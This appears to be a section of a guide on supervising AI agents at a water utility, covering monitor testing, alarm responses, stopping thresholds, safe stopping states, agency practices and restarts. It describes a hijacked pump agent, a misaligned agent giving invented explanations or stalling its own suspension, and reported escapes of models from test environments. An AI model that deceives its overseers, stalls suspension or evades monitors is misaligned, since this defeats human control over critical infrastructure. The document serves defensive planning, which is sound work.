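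The result depends on which cases the company plants. *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that the same AI monitor missed between 0.2 and 23 per cent of successful attacks, depending on how testers had produced them. At 10 harmful actions a week, the lower rate would mean about one miss a year and the higher rate more than two a week. The company should therefore draw its cases from several sources, such as past accidents, engineers' own mistakes and outside testers, and report the miss rate for each source separately, because an average could hide a type of harm that the monitor nearly always misses.

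In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices, one of which is to validate and secure monitors. The agencies recommend that both people and AI systems test an organisation's controls before it relies on them. The AI systems should run these tests only where an action outside their instructions could not harm critical systems. The agencies recommend drills and independent outside auditors as well. They say the practices may also apply to organisations that only use advanced agents.

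For the water company, this means running the tests on a copy of its control system, with no connection to the pumps. If it later plants test cases in live monitoring, the gateway has to recognise and discard them even when the monitor and the engineer both approve. Otherwise, a dangerous pump setting planted as a test could reach the pumps and burst a main.

Planted cases can test the human reviewers as well. Adding 100 a week to the 1,009 flags would take one reviewer a day and raise the share of harmful commands in the queue from 0.9 to almost 10 per cent. This may not make reviewers more alert, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting planted cases did not improve detection compared with having two people screen each image. The company should therefore use planted cases mainly to measure how many harmful commands its reviewers miss, and use that figure in its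 calculations instead of assuming they miss none.

The company should repeat these tests, like those of the agent itself, whenever it changes either model or the information either one receives, and it should run some of them at night. It should also send the monitor a few known harmful cases every day. If the monitor flags none of them, it may have stopped working, and the company can't take a lack of alarms to mean that nothing is wrong until someone repairs it.

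## Responding to an alarm and keeping the service running

When the monitor flags a command, the water company has to respond before it knows whether the agent is harmful. About 99 in every 100 flags are false alarms, so switching the agent off each time would interrupt useful work about 1,000 times a week. The company needs milder responses for most alarms and a way to run the plant without the agent for the worst ones.

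### Five responses, from a question to a shutdown

Suspending an agent means blocking its commands but keeping its memory, so it can resume where it stopped. Shutting it down means ending the program, revoking its keys and treating any restart as a new deployment. The three milder responses let the agent keep working.

| Response | Speed | Cost if the agent is harmless | Harm that stays possible |
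|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation | Seconds for an answer, minutes to check it | About $8 of an engineer's time | Everything, because the agent keeps working |
| Delay the command | Under a second | A $50 review, plus $1,000 a minute during a pressure fault | Harm from the agent's other commands |
| Reduce permissions | Seconds, if the smaller set is ready | The work the agent can no longer do | Anything the remaining permissions allow |
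| Suspend the agent | Seconds to block commands, longer to reach a safe state | Manual operation of its task | Effects of earlier commands, other copies, a hasty restart |
| Shut the agent down | As for suspension, but days to bring it back | Manual operation for longer, and the loss of its memory | Effects of earlier commands, other copies |

An agent's explanation is weak evidence of its intentions, because a misaligned agent can invent a plausible explanation. But it may include claims that an engineer can check. If the hijacked pump agent had cited the contractor's report, an engineer could have checked the maintenance schedule and found no flushing job.

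A command held for review can also go out of date. A correction that suits the pressure at 2 a.m. may be wrong half an hour later. If conditions have changed by the end of the review, the gateway should discard the command and let the agent propose a new one.

Staff can't work out the whole response during an alarm. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends a written policy that matches responses to defined scenarios, with software to enforce it automatically. In the talk *Incident Response Preparation AI Systems* (2026), Saul, who heads Amazon Web Services' incident response team, suggests preparing a decision tree covering what the organisation can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert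 about outside attackers who use AI agents, advises organisations to name the people who may take pre-approved, tested containment actions.

At the water company, the gateway could hold every flagged pump command automatically, and the engineer on shift could suspend any agent without waking a manager. The automatic hold matters because people respond far too slowly to stop a bad pump setting. The *AI Incident Response Playbook* from the consultancy RockCyber allows one hour to respond to a critical incident and a week for a minor one.

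### When stopping pays

Suppose a harmful agent costs the company $2 million for each day it keeps working, and running the plant by hand costs $30,000 a day. As with a review, stopping pays when the probability of harm, *p*, exceeds the cost of stopping divided by the loss it prevents:

*p* > $30,000 / $2,000,000 = 1.5%

Now suppose the staff who knew how to run the plant have left, and stopping the agent interrupts the supply at a cost of $1 million a day. The threshold becomes $1 million / $2 million, or 50 per cent. The agent is no more trustworthy than before, but the company now needs far stronger suspicion to justify stopping it.

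Here *p* is the probability that the agent will keep doing harm at that rate today. It is much lower than the 4.3 per cent chance that the agent would do serious harm in some situation. Under the earlier assumptions, a command flagged by one monitor has about a 0.9 per cent chance of being harmful, and a command flagged by two independent monitors has about a 45 per cent chance. If every harmful command came from an agent that would continue all day, neither company would stop its agent after one monitor's flag. After flags from both monitors, the company that can run by hand would stop its agent, and the dependent company would keep its agent running.

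Reducing permissions gives both companies another choice. Suppose tighter limits cut the possible loss to $200,000 a day and cost $5,000 a day in lost work. The average daily costs are then:

- continue unchanged: $2,000,000 × *p*
- reduce permissions: $5,000 + $200,000 × *p*
- suspend: $30,000, or $1 million if nobody can take over

| | Continue unchanged | Reduce permissions | Suspend |
|---|---|---|---|
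| Staff can run the plant | *p* below 0.3% | *p* from 0.3% to 12.5% | *p* above 12.5% |
| Staff can't run the plant | *p* below 0.3% | *p* above 0.3% | Never |

With this option available, one flag justifies tighter limits and two justify suspension, provided someone can take over. The dependent company in the bottom row is in a more worrying position. Even if it were certain that its agent was harmful, it would lose $205,000 a day under tighter limits, compared with $1 million a day without the agent. It would have to keep using an agent it knew to be harmful, and rely entirely on limits that the agent might be trying to get around. No regulator should accept that for drinking water, so the company has to avoid becoming that dependent.

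### Reaching a safe stopping state

Suspending an agent halfway through a job can cause the accident the company was trying to prevent. Suppose the pump agent is moving a district's supply from station A to station B. It closes station A's valve, and the company suspends it before it opens station B's. The district now has no water, although every command was correct. If the agent opens station B's valve first, an interruption leaves both stations connected, which the pipes can usually tolerate for a while.

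An agent that stops midway through a software update may likewise leave half the servers storing data in a format the other half can't read. If those servers relay alarms, control room operators may stop receiving them without knowing.

A safe stopping state is a condition that the plant can hold without the agent. Engineers could design one for the pumps as follows:

1. They choose the settings in advance, such as a fixed daily schedule of pump speeds. The agent's last command is a poor choice, because it may be the harmful one.
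2. They divide each job into steps that end in a condition the plant can hold. An ordinary suspension takes effect at the end of the current step.
3. They give a conventional controller the task of reaching the safe state. If it receives no signal from the gateway for a minute, it brings each pump to its scheduled speed gradually, to avoid a pressure surge.
4. They put a time limit on every step. Without one, a harmful agent could put off its own suspension by never finishing. If a step is itself dangerous, the engineer on shift can interrupt it at once.
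5. They interrupt the job at every step in a simulator and correct whatever goes wrong.

The company can update servers one small group at a time and keep the previous version where the agent can't delete it. An interruption then affects only one group, which staff can restore to that version.

A safe state may also last only a few hours. If an alarm forces the company to stop pumping when its tank holds 4,000 cubic metres above the safe minimum, and customers draw 1,000 an hour, staff have four hours to restart the pumps by hand. The control room should display that deadline, since an engineer who sees a stable plant may reasonably assume there is no hurry.

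### The ten practices as a response procedure

The ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA cover five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. They followed a summer in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies escaped test environments and hacked real organisations, according to CyberScoop. The practices therefore mainly address developers and testers. Hale (2026) adds in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that they apply especially to unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards. NSA (2026) nevertheless encourages every organisation that uses such systems to adopt the practices.

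A developer can usually end a test with little disruption. The agencies even recommend infrastructure that testers use once and discard. A water company can't discard its plant, so it has to add to each practice in the last three stages.

| Stage | Practice | What an infrastructure operator must add |
|---|---|---|
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | Sensor readings, water samples and copies of everything the agent read |
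| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | A safe stopping state, and people to take over |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Checks on the equipment and the water as well as the agent |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Hospitals, neighbouring utilities and the model's developer |
| Report | 9. Notify government | Water and public health regulators |
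| Report | 10. Share information publicly | Instructions to customers before any account of the cause |

The list puts saving evidence before shutdown, which makes sense when time allows because ending the program may erase the agent's memory. But if unsafe water could leave the plant, the company has to stop that first. Suspending the agent often blocks its commands while keeping its memory. CISA's alert also recommends practising how to save disk images and memory quickly, and storing logs on a separate system that nobody can tamper with.

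If an agent gives the water a bad dose of chlorine, the company has to stop the agent and also deal with the water already in the pipes. Staff have to work out how far that water has travelled, isolate that part of the network, warn customers and flush the pipes. They can begin before anyone knows why the agent gave that dose.

People outside the company may notice the harm first. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend giving affected third parties a way to report incidents. At a water company, whoever takes calls about a strong smell of chlorine must be able to reach the control room directly. The agencies also recommend scoring incidents by severity, but they list severity scores as an area for future work, so an operator has to write its own scale. The operator's ranking of critical resources is a sensible starting point.

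What an operator must report to government is less clear. Poireault (2026), in *US*, wrote in September that the United States was expected to move ahead soon with a law requiring critical infrastructure operators to report cyber incidents, but that key details remained uncertain. An agent's accidental error might not count as a cyber incident. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, a NIST presentation, distinguish attacks on AI systems from harm that AI systems cause, such as failures in critical infrastructure, and announce plans for separate guidance on each. Until that guidance exists, the company should ask its regulators which kinds of event they want reported, and how soon.

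### What emergency exercises have found

RAND, a research organisation, has run exercises on a much larger emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour game in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. They first faced a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it, were spreading through the world's computer networks, and had no known motive.

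Participants wanted very different, sometimes incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue agent, so they wanted a way to identify the culprit quickly. They also asked for secure communications, backup systems for critical infrastructure, and an advance plan for finding and shutting down compromised systems. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once agents had spread so widely.

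Four role-playing sessions can show what experienced people would want in an emergency, but not whether it would work. The scenario is also far more extreme than a pump agent malfunctioning. The useful finding for a utility is that uncertainty about who or what was to blame caused delay. The water company can avoid much of that delay by separating the first steps, which protect the water whatever the cause, from later ones such as calling the police or replacing the model.

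*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a separate RAND study (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommends agreed steps for escalation and regular exercises, and warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. The company could set a simple threshold of its own. For example, it could call its regulator whenever a suspended agent keeps sending commands, because that means the suspension has failed.

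In the second exercise of CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, AI companies and infrastructure operators that were adopting AI tried out a draft plan for sharing information during an incident. An operator can learn from such an exercise whom to call at the developer outside business hours and whether that person can be reached.

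### Running the plant by hand

The most practical advice on manual operation comes from a programme designed for cyberattacks and other crises. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) advises operators to identify the systems that a critical service needs, since much of their operational technology may not be vital, and then to choose where they would cut those systems off from other networks. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* (2026) reports that CISA and other agencies jointly issued further guidance in July 2026 on isolating vital systems and keeping them running.

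CISA asks operators to prepare for isolation lasting "weeks to months", according to Cybersecurity Dive. TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation* reports that operators should assume the internet, telephone networks and vendors may be unreliable, list their critical customers, and decide how much service each must receive. A water company might promise full pressure to hospitals and a reduced supply to golf courses.

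These plans apply directly to AI agents, though they were not written for them. If a developer hosts the agent's model, the agent stops working as soon as the plant cuts its outside connections, so a drill for isolating the plant also lets operators practise working without the agent. Crowell's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, a law firm's summary, notes that recovery may also depend on an outside server that checks software licences. It stresses that operators should practise manual operation in drills instead of relying on written plans.

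A company can sustain manual operation only if enough people stay practiced at it. Suppose running the pumps by hand takes two engineers at all times, which is 336 hours of work a week. If only three engineers have done it in the past year, each would have to work 112 hours. They could manage a night, but not more than a few days. The company should count the people who have recently done each task by hand, because that number limits how long it can suspend the agent.

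Drills help staff stay able to run the service without the agent. The company could begin on a simulator, then stop the agent from acting for a day in a season of low demand, while letting it read live data so that it can return quickly. Staff should record how long the takeover took, what they got wrong and which information they lacked. Some drills should come at night and without warning, because a team that has had all week to prepare will probably perform better than it would in a real alarm.

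Four drill days a year at $30,000 each cost $120,000. On a day when *p* is 45 per cent and tighter limits wouldn't contain the harm, a company that can stop the agent loses $30,000 instead of an average of $900,000. The drills would pay for themselves if such a day came about once every seven years. They also prepare staff for outages unrelated to a harmful agent. Geller (2026) reported in *Infrastructure security alliance tells CEOs to prioritize assets, test response and recovery* that, after the technology failures of November 2026, a trade group called the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure urged chief executives to test their response and recovery.

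### When suspending one model removes every agent

If an alarm points to a flaw in a model that all five tasks share, the company may have to suspend all five agents at once, and perhaps the monitor too. The developer might also withdraw the model from every customer on the same day. Neighbouring utilities that had promised to lend engineers would then need those engineers themselves.

Fallback plans that work individually can fail when the company needs them all at once. If the plans for pumps, server updates and maintenance all rely on the same four engineers, the company can carry out only one of them at a time. It should therefore hold at least one drill a year that suspends all agents that run on the same model. The company should also decide which tasks can wait. Log summaries can stop for a week without harm, and most maintenance changes can wait a few days, which frees people for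 the pumps.

A replacement agent helps only if it runs on a different model from the original and doesn't rely on the same false report. The company could run another developer's agent in the background, where it would read live data and record what it would do, with its permission to send commands switched off. Staff would then have some evidence of how it behaves before they needed to use it.

The company can't fully trust the standby agent either, so it should start reviewing the standby before it takes over. Once in charge, the standby should at first only propose settings for an engineer to approve, even if the suspended agent had been allowed to act without approval within fixed limits. The company also needs a plan for when neither agent is available. Otherwise, staff would be under pressure to restart one of them too soon to keep the service running.

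### Restoring access

The stopping rule also applies to restarting, so a company that depends heavily on an agent will stop a harmful one later and restart it sooner. A company that can run by hand for $30,000 a day would keep the agent off until *p* falls below 1.5 per cent, while one that loses $1 million a day without the agent would restart it at just under 50 per cent.

Tech Jack Solutions (2026), a vendor, offers a checklist for restoring an agent after it has deleted or corrupted data. Staff test the backups, make sure the agent can't reach the systems that protect them, compare restored data with a known good copy, and check the agent's access. A security review then has to approve the restart, and staff watch the agent for 30 days. For a pump agent, the conditions could be:

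- Engineers can explain what caused the alarm, and have corrected it.
- Pump settings, sensor ranges and the maintenance schedule match trusted copies.
- The agent's model version, instructions, keys and permissions match the approved record.
- The agent handles a replay of the situation that set off the alarm, along with several variations of it.
- Staff have tested the suspension again, including the safe stopping state.
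- A senior manager approves the restart after hearing what remains uncertain.

The last condition reflects federal advice, which CyberScoop noted, that executives be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart work. At a utility, it makes sense to require an executive for the restart but not for the stop, because an hour's delay matters much more when an agent may be doing harm.

If engineers can't explain the alarm, the agent may still be worth using with less authority. It could go back to proposing settings, with an engineer seeing each one. A month without a harmful proposal would be modest evidence of safety. At one setting every 15 minutes, the agent would propose 2,880 in 30 days, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 960 on its rate of harmful proposals.

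### Correcting a false foe

If the alarm was false, the company should promptly restore the agent to its former position. Making it repeat every stage would add weeks of lost work to the original mistake. Engineers should call an alarm false only if they can identify the harmless cause, and not just because they found nothing wrong. The cause might be a failed credential renewal or a flushing job that someone forgot to enter in the schedule.

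They should then correct that cause without making the monitor less sensitive in general. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 false alarms in a week come from flushing jobs that the monitor has no record of. Giving it the current maintenance schedule could remove those 300 without changing the threshold. Flags would fall from 1,009 to 709, and the share that are correct would rise from 0.9 to 1.3 per cent. Raising the threshold could remove as many false alarms, but it would also let some harmful commands through.

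An exception can also be too broad. If the monitor had accepted high pressure whenever an agent mentioned flushing, it would have allowed the hijacked agent's command at 2 a.m. The exception should require a matching job in the schedule, and the pump agent must not be able to edit that schedule. Before putting the new rule into use, the company should retest the monitor with its planted harmful commands.

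An engineer who suspends a harmless agent may have made the right decision. With a threshold of 1.5 per cent, most suspensions just above it will turn out to be unnecessary, and the company accepted those mistakes when it chose the threshold. A manager who criticises each one will teach staff to wait for certainty. It is better to judge each suspension by what the engineer could have known at the time, and to tell the whole shift what caused the alarm and what has changed since. Staff should also hear about the correct alarms. There are nine of these a week among 1,000 false ones, so an engineer could otherwise go several shifts without learning that any alarm had stopped real harm.
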